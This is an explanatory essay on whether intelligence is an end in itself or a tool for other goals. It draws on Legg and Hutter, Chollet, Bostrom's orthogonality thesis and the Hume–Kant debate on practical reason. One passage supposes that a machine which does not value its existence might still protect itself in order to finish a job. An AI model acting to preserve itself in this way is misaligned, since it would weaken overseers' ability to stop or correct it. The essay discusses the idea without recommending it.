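# Is intelligence an objective in itself or an instrument of other goals?

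## What do intelligence, goal and optimising process mean?

Most AI researchers and many philosophers use "intelligence" for the capacity to predict, plan and find effective means across many situations. Philosophers of reason have long asked whether it is an objective in itself or an instrument of other goals, and biologists face a version of the question when they ask why large brains evolved. On one view, intelligence is a tool that serves whatever aims its possessor has, and it exists because some process favoured its effects. On the opposing view, intelligence has ends of its own, either because a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise which aims deserve pursuit or because it would come to value understanding for its own sake. The question matters more in practice now that people build and train artificial systems, whose abilities and aims need not resemble those of any animal.

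### Origin, function and motive

As people usually put it, the question combines three others. The first is what process produced intelligence (its origin). The second is which of its effects explain why it exists or why someone keeps it in use (its function). The third is what an intelligent system is trying to achieve (its motive).

The AI researcher Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that human cognition arose as a set of evolutionary solutions to particular problems in particular environments. He adds that because evolution also favoured adaptability, people can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, though neither activity shaped their evolution. If he is right, natural selection is the origin of these abilities and coping with ancestral problems is their function, but we cannot infer from either that a particular woman does linear algebra for pleasure.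 Nor can we infer an ability's origin from the goal it serves. Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997, both aimed at checkmate (if a machine of that kind can be said to aim), but his skill came from a human brain and long practice, while Deep Blue's came from engineers. A capacity can also have an origin but no function of its own, as when a trait spreads only because it is linked to another trait that selection favoured.

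An agent's origin is still evidence about its motives. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an alien that had evolved would probably have motives to do with food, injury, predators or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these and could aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The evidence is weak, however, because the number of offspring, which evolution favours, is so different from the intelligence it sometimes produces. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that if an intelligence test measured success by number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on earth.

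### A narrow and a wide sense of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers include standards for good ends in its definition. His example is Derek Parfit's imagined man, who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the narrow sense.

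The wide sense adds the ability to judge which goals are worth having. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) call this sense general intelligence. They argue that because people can evidently reflect on their goals and change them, a machine that far exceeded human cognitive performance should be able to do the same. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that the goal is not worthwhile and take up another.

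Whether an argument is valid can depend on which of these senses it uses. Müller and Cannon examine a common case for the view that advanced AI endangers humanity. The case combines the premise that machines will surpass people in virtually every intellectual domain with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They argue that the first premise needs the wide sense of intelligence and the second needs the narrow one, so the conclusion does not follow. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and that the narrow sense is therefore enough for both premises.

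Part of this disagreement is about words. The narrow definition ignores the quality of aims, so a brilliant planner with terrible aims is no less intelligent for having them, while the wide definition makes the same planner less intelligent by stipulation. Neither definition settles whether better planners in fact tend to judge ends better. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) warns that it is bad practice to settle an open empirical question through a definition, though it does so in a related debate about whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. The paper also helps explain why the wide sense remains appealing. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so to call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it.

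*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six rival definitions, finds no consensus, and borrows a method for judging definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement is neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory. He judged it by its similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. In his work on "probability", he concluded that disputants were using one word for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and gave each its own name. The same solution suits "intelligence". If the word keeps its narrow sense and the supposed capacity to judge final goals is called "terminal rationality", one can ask whether having the first leads to having the second, a question that is hard to state when "intelligence"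 is used in its wide sense.

### Where the goal sits in a measure of intelligence

Chen's own proposal defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and to benefit from the predictions. "Benefit" presupposes some standard of what is good for the agent, and any measure based on success needs such a standard from somewhere. Legg and Hutter are unusually explicit about its source. They condensed some seventy definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the sentence into a formula:

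Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbol π stands for the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that assigns probabilities, given the history, to what the agent will observe next and to the reward, a number between 0 and 1, that comes with the observation. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. To keep the total finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The set E contains all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

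Since E is infinite, the environments cannot all count equally. Each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. This weighting applies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best, scores higher.

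Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. A player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the player were paid only for correctly guessing two heads, the best policy would be to guess two, even though the coins and the player's abilities had not changed. In the formula, this change is a different environment, μ. The goal is therefore part of the environment, and so part of the test.

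Legg and Hutter add that, in a narrow sense, the agent does have one fixed goal, which is to maximise reward, whatever the environment rewards. They assume this goal at the outset, so their formula is not evidence that intelligence brings a goal with it. The theory that reward maximisation explains how intelligence arises is a separate claim. The assumption also means that the measure cannot distinguish an agent that is unable to get reward from one that is unwilling to. Legg and Hutter place an agent that acts at random at the bottom of the scale, apart from agents that actively try to do badly. An agent that predicted superbly but used its predictions to avoid reward would score below the random one. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

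No program can compute K exactly, so any real test has to approximate it. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter consider this minor, since changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant, but a constant of twenty bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of reference computer "highly nontrivial".

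Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill. He argues that developers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play when it beat top human players, yet within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to defeat it. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for prior knowledge, experience and how much the tasks differ from what the system has already met. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and takes the range of human tasks as the only workable frame of reference. But a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*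 (2024) accepts efficient learning only as a manifestation of intelligence, not as the whole of it.

Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter about the place of the goal more than their dispute suggests. Each of Chollet's tasks includes a function that scores the responses. He assumes that the system has the "goal" of producing programs that score well, and says he does not try to model why it should pursue this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a later test, built on his definition, that goes a little further. It places the player in small game-like worlds without instructions, where the player has to work out what counts as winning, and it lists "goal-setting" among the abilities under test. But the designers fixed each level's win condition beforehand. A player can discover that condition but not replace it, so the test measures skill at inferring a goal, which falls within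 the narrow sense of intelligence.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and outer optimisers

Häggström gives the standard distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as steps towards other goals. Filing a tax return, for example, is an instrumental goal for most people. The distinction depends on why an agent wants something, so the same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom gives the example of survival, which humans seem to value partly for its own sake. A machine that placed no such value on its existence might still protect itself in order to finish a job. Intelligence can also be either kind of goal, since a student may want to understand physics for the sake of understanding or to earn a salary.

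Goals in this sense belong to agents, whereas an outer optimiser is a process that shapes a system by selecting among variants, as natural selection does with organisms and training does with neural networks. Its criterion is the quantity that determines which variants persist, and the system it shapes may or may not have that quantity as a goal. Chollet draws a related distinction between a process and its product. He treats the algorithm that trains a network to play a game as the intelligent system, and the finished network as merely its output. But he grants that evolution fits many accepted definitions of intelligence. Since evolution's products include people, a process and its product can both be intelligent. Success on a criterion can also be a poor guide to how the product works, as chess shows. Researchers in the 1970s expected that a program able to win would need human-like planning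 and learning. The winning programs instead relied on search that was of little use outside similar board games, which Chollet explains by arguing that once someone fixes the objective, development takes whatever shortcuts satisfy it.

### A route planner with a movable destination

A small program that finds routes on a grid illustrates how search relates to a goal. The grid has nine cells, with a wall at the centre, and each step goes up, down, left or right.

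```
A  B  C
D  #  F
G  H  I
```

The planner keeps a list of cells to examine, which at first contains only A. It takes the first unexamined cell on the list and checks whether that cell is the destination. If so, it stops and traces its steps back to A. If not, it adds every open neighbour not already on the list to the end, in the order right, down, left, up, and records which cell led to each.

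With C as the destination, the planner examines A, B, D and C and returns the route A–B–C. With G as the destination, it examines A, B, D, C and G and returns A–D–G. The procedure is the same in both cases, and the runs are identical until the check at C, which succeeds in the first and fails in the second. Cell D serves as an instrumental goal on the way to G. If D is walled off, the planner returns the longer route A–B–C–F–I–H–G, with the destination unchanged. If someone sets the destination to the walled centre, the planner examines all eight open cells and reports that no route exists. The planner's origin and function are also separate matters, because its code would run in the same way whether a programmer wrote it or an automated search over programs found it, and whether it steers a hospital trolley or a character in a game.

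In this design, search and target can vary independently because the destination is stored in a variable that the search reads but never changes. Müller and Cannon describe purely instrumental intelligence similarly, as a system that receives a goal and a formal description of its surroundings and finds a good solution. Not every mind necessarily has such a variable. A brain or a trained network may have acquired its skills and aims together, leaving no single place where an engineer could replace the aim without affecting the skill. The planner also has no operation for assessing a destination, so its indifference between C and G is not evidence about minds that can reflect on their goals. Bostrom himself accepts some limits on this independence. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent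 for long.

Even in the planner, the search method is independent of the goal only when the new goal is a different destination. Suppose that someone wants the longest route from A to G that visits no cell twice. The answer is the six-move path around the edge, but the procedure still returns A–D–G, because it examines cells in order of their distance from the start and so always finds a shortest route first. The new goal requires a new search method. Human problem-solving has a similar limit. Chollet cites experiments on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of points. With few points, people quickly find tours close to the best, apparently by using perceptual strategies that evolved for moving about. When they were asked for the longest tour instead, they did worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. These results about human skill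 do not refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns possible minds, but they do count against assuming that an actual mind, shaped by selection, will be equally good at pursuing whatever goal it happens to have.

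## Can reason choose ends, or only means?

Unlike the route planner, people sometimes ask whether an ambition is worth the trouble and give it up. Philosophers disagree about what happens when they do. Followers of the Scottish philosopher David Hume hold that reasoning only informs people about the world, and that only a desire can make them abandon an aim. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that reason can itself require or forbid an aim. If the Humeans are right, nobody has terminal rationality, and a better reasoner is only better at getting what it already wants.

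### Hume on reason and passion

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason alone can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a passion. By "passion" he means any desire, aversion or emotion, including quiet ones that people hardly feel. He says reasoning traces either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or relations of cause and effect. Arithmetic moves nobody by itself; a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt. Knowledge of causes moves people only if they already care about one of the things it connects, so Hume concludes that the impulse to act "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Someone who fears pain will avoid whatever she learns would cause it, but if she were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning of the connection would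 not change her conduct.

Hume concludes that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He is making this argument when he writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When people feel that reason has overcome a passion, Hume thinks they have mistaken a calm passion for reason. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can govern conduct without much feeling, and since reasoning also involves little feeling, people confuse the two. On this account, a smoker who throws away his cigarettes after reading about lung cancer is acting on a calm desire to live, which his reading has directed towards quitting.

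Hume's other argument is that a passion cannot be contrary to reason because it cannot disagree with the facts. A judgement can be false because it represents things as being a certain way. A passion such as anger, he claims, represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing. He allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on belief in something that does not exist, or when they misjudge causes and choose means that will not work. But the mistake is then in the judgement, and the passion usually gives way once they correct it. A woman who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious stops longing for it when someone convinces her that it is not. Where there is no such mistake, Hume holds that it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

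This second argument confines reason to the discovery of truth and falsehood. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), point out that Hume therefore cannot criticise some plain failures to take the means to an end. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Broome, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so by Hume's standard he does nothing contrary to reason. Many scholars conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though others dispute that reading. Hume may therefore not have held the view that philosophers now call Humean, which is that the man on the windowsill is irrational and that failures like his are the only kind of irrationality in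 action.

### Direction of fit

Hume's comparison of anger with height is hard to accept, because people are normally angry at someone about something. Modern defenders of his position grant that desires have objects, and base their argument on how desires relate to those objects.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between beliefs and intentions with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. A belief is like the detective's list, since a person should change it if she finds that the world is different. Intentions and desires are like the shopper's list. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) gives the example of someone who intends to go shopping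 on Wednesday. When she notices that she hasn't gone yet, she keeps the intention and goes on Wednesday. John Searle named this contrast "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs have to fit the world, whereas people try to make the world fit their intentions.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, builds an argument on this contrast, replacing the metaphor of fit with a description of what beliefs and desires do. Someone who sees that a window is shut tends to lose any belief that it is open, but a desire that it be open tends to survive and disposes her to open it. Smith then argues that having a motivating reason, one that could explain what a person does, partly consists in having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that disposes one to bring the world into line with it, and such a state is a desire. He concludes that whenever someone acts for a reason, a desire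 is part of the explanation, and belief alone would not have been enough.

One objection is that a single state might function as both a belief and a desire. A man's conviction that he ought to visit a sick friend may dispose him to go, as a desire does, and may disappear when he learns that the friend has recovered, as a belief does. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a different worry. Hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit of desires without being desires, and Smith accommodates them by restating his thesis in terms of "pro-attitudes". But if a pro-attitude is defined as whatever gets a person to act, then every action involves one by definition, and the thesis is uninformative.

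Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle where desires come from. A Kantian can agree that a desire is present whenever someone acts, and add that reasoning sometimes produced it. To rule this out, a Humean must also show that reasoning can produce a new desire only from one the person already has, and direction of fit does not establish that. Smith's own later work shows how much remains open. Way reports in *Instrumental Rationality* that Smith later argued that rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, and that on this understanding it can be rational to be moral.

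### Weber and Horkheimer

The sociologist Max Weber similarly distinguished two kinds of rational action. Action is instrumentally rational when people weigh means, ends and side effects against one another. It is value-rational when they do something because they believe it is right, beautiful or holy in itself, whatever its chances of success. Max Horkheimer, a leading figure in the Frankfurt School of social criticism, complained in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that modern societies had come to recognise only reasoning about means. He argued that people calculated ever more efficiently but had lost the idea that an aim could itself be unreasonable, and so left the choice of aims to custom and power. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, whose title alludes to Horkheimer's, lists Weber, Horkheimer and Hannah Arendt among the critics of "instrumental reason". Horkheimer's complaint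 is largely about the effects of believing that reason is only an instrument, and a Humean could regret those effects while still thinking the belief true.

### What "all practical rationality is instrumental" can mean

The slogan that all practical rationality is instrumental can express several claims. Kolodny and Brunero distinguish one about incoherence, one about reasons and one about deliberation. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

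The claim about incoherence is that a person's aims and actions are incoherent only when she intends an end, believes that some means is necessary for it, and does not intend the means. By this standard, a man is not incoherent if he intends to spend the evening at work and also intends to spend it at the cinema, knowing that he cannot do both. Nor is a man who refuses to do what he believes he ought to do. Both men seem plainly incoherent, so the claim is probably too strong. It also has no bearing on which ends are worth having.

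The claim about reasons is that a reason to do something is always that doing it would help bring about a desired or valuable state of affairs. This excludes reasons of respect. Someone might keep a promise to a dead friend because it honours the friendship, without expecting any good to come of it, but under this claim honouring the friendship would not count as a reason. The claim leaves open whether states of affairs matter because people want them or because they are good. A utilitarian who thinks happiness is valuable whether or not anybody wants it could therefore accept the claim without being a Humean.

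The claim about deliberation, which denies terminal rationality, is that people can reason only about means. On this view, they can find out what they most want, but there is no further question of whether it is worth wanting. The claim still allows criticism of some ends. For example, a man who wants health above all but intends out of habit to smoke has adopted an end that conflicts with his own stronger desire.

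### Desires, values and the man who wants a nuclear war

The claims about reasons and about deliberation both follow from a desire-based theory of reasons, according to which a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires (desires for final goals), taken as a whole. In subjective versions of the theory, her reasons depend on what she believes about her circumstances, and in objective versions they depend on the facts. If a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, she has reason to pour from it according to a subjective version but not according to an objective one. Value-based theorists instead hold that people's reasons depend on what is valuable independently of what they want.

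Kolodny and Brunero compare desire-based and value-based theories of reasons using a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, which he knows he can do only by pressing a certain button. He intends both to start the war and to press the button, so his attitudes cohere. On a desire-based theory, he also ought to press it. On a value-based theory, he presumably ought not to, even if he is perfectly rational in the sense of being coherent, because a nuclear war has no value that could give him a reason.

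Most people will find the desire-based verdict hard to accept. A Humean can soften it by calling the man cruel and dangerous, and by saying that everybody else has excellent reasons to restrain him. She denies only that he has made an error of reasoning. But Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a case in which this answer seems weaker. Annabel has a two-year-old child and cares about nothing except her career. It seems obvious that she has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food, although feeding him is not one of her ends. A desire-based theorist can point out that his crying disturbs her or that she might be prosecuted, but these are not the reasons most people would give. Value-based theorists can easily explain why Annabel has a reason to feed him, but they have to say what makes a thing valuable independently of anyone's desires, and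 how that value could give a reason to a person who does not care about it.

### Do ends need authority of their own?

If people can reason only about means, it is unclear why they should take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends, cannot stand alone. She contends that nothing requires people to take the means to any end unless other principles direct them to adopt certain ends.

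A case from Raz helps to explain why. A would-be murderer does not give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. He would have a reason to poison him only if he had a reason to kill him, and he has none. If the same holds for ends in general, an end gives a person reason to take the means only when there is already a reason to pursue the end. An instrumentalist who accepts this rule but recognises no original source of reasons is left with no reasons at all. Robert Nozick and Jean Hampton also argued that there must be more to rationality than the instrumental kind. Some people trust the instrumental "ought" because it seems to fit a scientific picture of the world better than the moral "ought" does. Hampton replied that if it is mysterious how a fact could require a person to be honest, it is just as mysterious how one could require her to buy a ticket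 because she intends to travel.

Humeans have two main replies. Way introduces the first by distinguishing instrumentalism, the view that the only principles of practical rationality are instrumental, from the desire-based view that a person's reasons depend on her desires. A desire-based theorist can allow reasons for final goals. According to Donald Hubin, for example, she may hold that wanting to do something for its own sake is a reason to do it. Gilbert Harman and Mark Schroeder suggest that one desire can even provide a reason to acquire another final goal. A person who wants pleasure has a reason to want friendship for its own sake, because people who want friendship in that way get more pleasure. These reasons all start from desires, so Korsgaard's argument does not refute the desire-based view.

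This reply works against the argument as she states it, but a similar problem about the murderer remains. If wanting something for its own sake is enough to provide a reason, a man who wants to kill for its own sake has a reason to kill. Schroeder and others observe that a reason can sound odd to mention simply because other reasons vastly outweigh it, which would explain why people are reluctant to say the man has one. But this explanation works only if he has other desires that outweigh his desire to kill. For someone like the madman, whose strongest desire is for the war, a desire-based theorist has to accept the conclusion.

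The second reply gives up the idea that reasons pass from ends to means. Several philosophers, including Broome, take the instrumental principle to require only that people not intend an end while failing to take a means they believe is necessary to it. A would-be murderer who believes he needs poison but has not bought it can satisfy this requirement either by buying it or by abandoning the murder. On this reading, the principle does not depend on ends having authority, and it could be one of a set of coherence rules that make up all of practical rationality.

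The requirement applies to everyone whatever they want, which is awkward for instrumentalists who take this route and also believe that all reasons depend on desires. It is also not obvious what reason people have to be coherent for its own sake. *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a further difficulty about ends that a person cannot give up. A ruler who cannot give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief that he must kill his rival to do so can satisfy the requirement only by intending the killing. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for what they ought to do, then he ought to intend it. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and disappears where a person cannot revise his ends. On that view, whether a fixed goal gives rise to instrumental reasons depends on whether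 its owner could have revised it.

Hampton's point requires a different answer. Way reports Stephen Finlay's proposal that "if you intend the end, you ought to take the means" amounts to little more than the claim that you will not achieve the end otherwise. This makes the instrumental "ought" less mysterious by treating it as a statement of fact, but it has trouble explaining why the man on the windowsill, who knows that fact, is irrational.

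### Carroll's tortoise and the person who will not take the means

Some philosophers have hoped to show that the instrumental principle is special by adapting a puzzle from a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles offers him an extra premise, that if the first two statements are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts it and still does not draw the conclusion. More premises would not help, because accepting a statement of a rule is different from using it, and the tortoise refuses to use *modus ponens*, the rule that takes a reasoner from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q".

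The practical version concerns someone who has an end and will not act on it. Suppose a woman intends to catch the early train and believes she must set an alarm, but does not intend to set one. A friend suggests that she also adopt the end of taking the means to her ends. She agrees, but she draws no practical conclusions from her ends, so the alarm remains unset. The friend could go on proposing ends indefinitely without changing this.

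Peter Railton uses this regress against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. Railton thinks she is already committed to instrumental rationality, since she is asking whether complying would serve her ends. She cannot dismiss that commitment as one more optional end, because if it were only that, the regress would begin. James Dreier goes further, arguing that nobody can give a reason to a person who never moves from ends to means, just as nobody can give the tortoise a reason to believe anything by argument. Accepting instrumental rationality is therefore a condition of being open to reasons, and he concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

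Kolodny and Brunero find neither conclusion secure. The sceptic can agree that instrumental rationality is a disposition she exercises on whatever ends she has, and not one of those ends. This stops the regress, but she can still ask why she ought to exercise the disposition, as someone with a talent can ask why she should use it. Dreier's premise concerns what a creature must be like to respond to reasons, and does not settle what the reasons are. Even if everyone who can be given reasons must be disposed to take means to ends, Annabel's reason to buy food may still come from her child's need.

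The disposition answer helps explain how intelligence can serve goals without being one of them. The route planner searches for a path to C, and its designer does not need to list "find efficient paths" among its destinations. Adding it to the list would not make up for a missing search procedure. Similarly, a person can be good at finding means without having that as an aim, though she may also come to value the skill.

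### Kant and Korsgaard on willing an end

Kant thought that reason gives two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they have a certain end. For example, "take the admissions test" applies to people who intend to go to law school, and stops applying if they change their minds. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help a person drowning nearby, applies to people whatever their ends are. Philippa Foot objected that a command can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey. The rules of etiquette, for example, apply even to a man who does not care about them, but he may have no reason to follow them.

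Kant's followers begin their answer with hypothetical imperatives, which Humeans accept. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs him. Willing an end is more than wanting it, because it involves having settled on getting it. A man can coherently want an expensive car without ever considering the sort of job that would pay for it. Korsgaard claims that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end", so a person who wills an end and neglects the means fails to live up to her own commitment. Korsgaard adds that a person whom timidity, idleness or depression always diverted from her ends would never really will anything. Her desires would just take turns moving her, with no agent deciding between them.

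Korsgaard moves from means to ends by claiming that nobody can will an end without regarding it as in some way good and taking herself to have a reason for it. If that is right, a person cannot treat her ends simply as facts about her psychology. By pursuing them, she has already judged them worth pursuing, and that judgment may be mistaken.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than having beliefs and desires, but questions whether choosing an end involves endorsing it. A man may decide, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. If he means to meet her on Thursday and forgets to arrange it, he seems as instrumentally irrational as anyone else who neglects the means to an end, although he sees no good in the affair. Korsgaard also argues that a person who always gives way would not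 exist as an agent, but a single lapse does not threaten anyone's agency, so this threat cannot be the reason to avoid each lapse. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* criticises her reading of Kant for confusing the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning.

An instrumentalist can accept much of Korsgaard's argument and remain an instrumentalist. Kant himself compares a doctor who means to cure a patient with a poisoner who means to kill one. Both are committed to the necessary steps in the same sense. If willing involves only this commitment, it places no limit on people's ends. A Kantian must also show that regarding an end as good commits a person to standards that everybody shares. Kant proposed that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Whether the bare idea of having a will leads to that principle is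 a separate and much disputed question.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Other critics of instrumentalism offer no theory of the will and simply describe an end that seems irrational. The best-known example, from *Reasons and persons* (Parfit, 1984), is a man who does not mind agony if it falls on a future Tuesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on a Wednesday and that he will be the one to feel it. He has no superstition about Tuesdays and plans efficiently, so Hume would find nothing in him contrary to reason. Most people who consider the case judge that his reasoning has gone badly wrong, because the day of the week is no reason to care less. Parfit compared the man's attitude with the common habit of postponing an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. He thought that having an ordeal later was no reason to accept a worse one.

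Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man by distinguishing two versions of the story. In the first, he is indifferent to Tuesdays only in advance, and his preferences change at midnight. When he wakes up on Tuesday, he tries to cancel the operation that his earlier self arranged, so the two selves work against each other. In the second, his indifference lasts through Tuesday, and he must bear the pain with the detachment of a monk on hot coals. He then hardly suffers in the ordinary sense, and his preference no longer looks absurd.

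*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)*, a philosopher's blog post, replies that Street has changed the example. Street's man, who feels detached from pain every seventh day, is responding to how the pain feels. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell from his detachment that it was Tuesday. Parfit's man is supposed to feel pain identically every day and object to it less only because it falls on a Tuesday. The post tests this indifference by making him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, while believing it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer dreadfully for no benefit, and he seems as irrational as he did at first.

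The test removes Street's way of making the man sympathetic, but it does not require an instrumentalist to condemn him. She can accept that such a man is possible and deny that he makes any mistake, as Hume did about people who prefer their own lesser good. The evidence against her is an intuition about a hypothetical man. It may come from the difficulty of imagining him without assuming that he is confused, which he is not, or from horror at what Tuesday will be like. A desire-based theorist might instead appeal to the man's desire on Tuesday for the pain to stop. She must then explain why a future desire should count now, a problem that Shemmer (2019) takes up in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*.

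Coherence alone may not be enough to show that a man who cares about pain on every day except Tuesday is irrational. Someone who believes that reason requires only coherence might criticise him for making an arbitrary exception to a concern he already has, without claiming that pain is bad in itself. But he may have no general concern about pain. If he has only ever cared about pain that does not fall on a Tuesday, no two of his attitudes conflict. Calling Tuesday an exception assumes that pain matters in the same way whatever day it falls on, which is already a judgement about what is worth caring about. Anyone who thinks the man irrational for that reason has accepted that reason can assess ends.

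### Deliberation that makes an end specific

Parfit's example is deliberately bizarre, but a different argument comes from ordinary deliberation, much of which starts from ends too vague to act on. In an example Sylvan takes from Henry Richardson, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, thinks that it would be very nice, and decides to have it. She wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to the further result of having eaten something light and vegetarian, and she did not want it in particular before she read the menu. Her reasoning has given her a more definite final goal than the one she started with.

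Sylvan describes a similar case about respect. Someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy works out what this requires at the moment, and decides to knock and wait for an answer. On this occasion, knocking is what respecting privacy consists in, not something that causes it in the way a switch causes light. Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams went further and held that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. Which means would produce a result is a factual question, and a person could answer it without caring about the result. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives, likewise classes the search for suitable means as a theoretical question. If so, practical reason is left with deciding what to aim at.

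Instrumentalists can respond by using "means" more broadly. Kolodny and Brunero note that many philosophers count the parts of an activity as means to it, as playing one bar is a means to playing a sonata. By that usage, eating the salad is a means to eating something light. Sylvan objects that this misdescribes how the diner thinks, and he seems right. Instrumentalists have a stronger reply, which is to accept his description but point out that the diner already wanted a light meal and that the salad appealed to tastes she already had. Her reasoning made an existing goal more specific, without supplying a goal to someone who lacked any relevant desire.

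Williams's own position suggests that this reply is correct but incomplete. He believed that people deliberate about ends, yet he also wrote one of the most influential defences of a desire-based theory of reasons. In his view, people deliberate from the motives they have, but they do so partly by imagining what it would be like to get what they want, which can extinguish some desires and create others. A young man who wants to be a soldier may picture the life vividly enough to lose interest in it. Someone can therefore reject the claim that all deliberation is about means and still think, as Hume did, that every change of aim starts from an existing motive. But this makes the Humean requirement a weak restriction, because people have so many motives that reflection could lead them to aims very different from those they started with.

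### A perfect reasoner with an odd goal

Suppose a reasoner never makes an error of fact or inference, and its only final goal is the one in Bostrom's example, counting the grains of sand on a beach. If Hume is right, its reasoning alone will never give it a motive to stop. Another passion, such as a love of company, might do so once the reasoner realised how lonely the work would be. But it has no other passion, so new knowledge can only help it count. A desire-based theorist would add that it ought to count, since counting best satisfies its desires.

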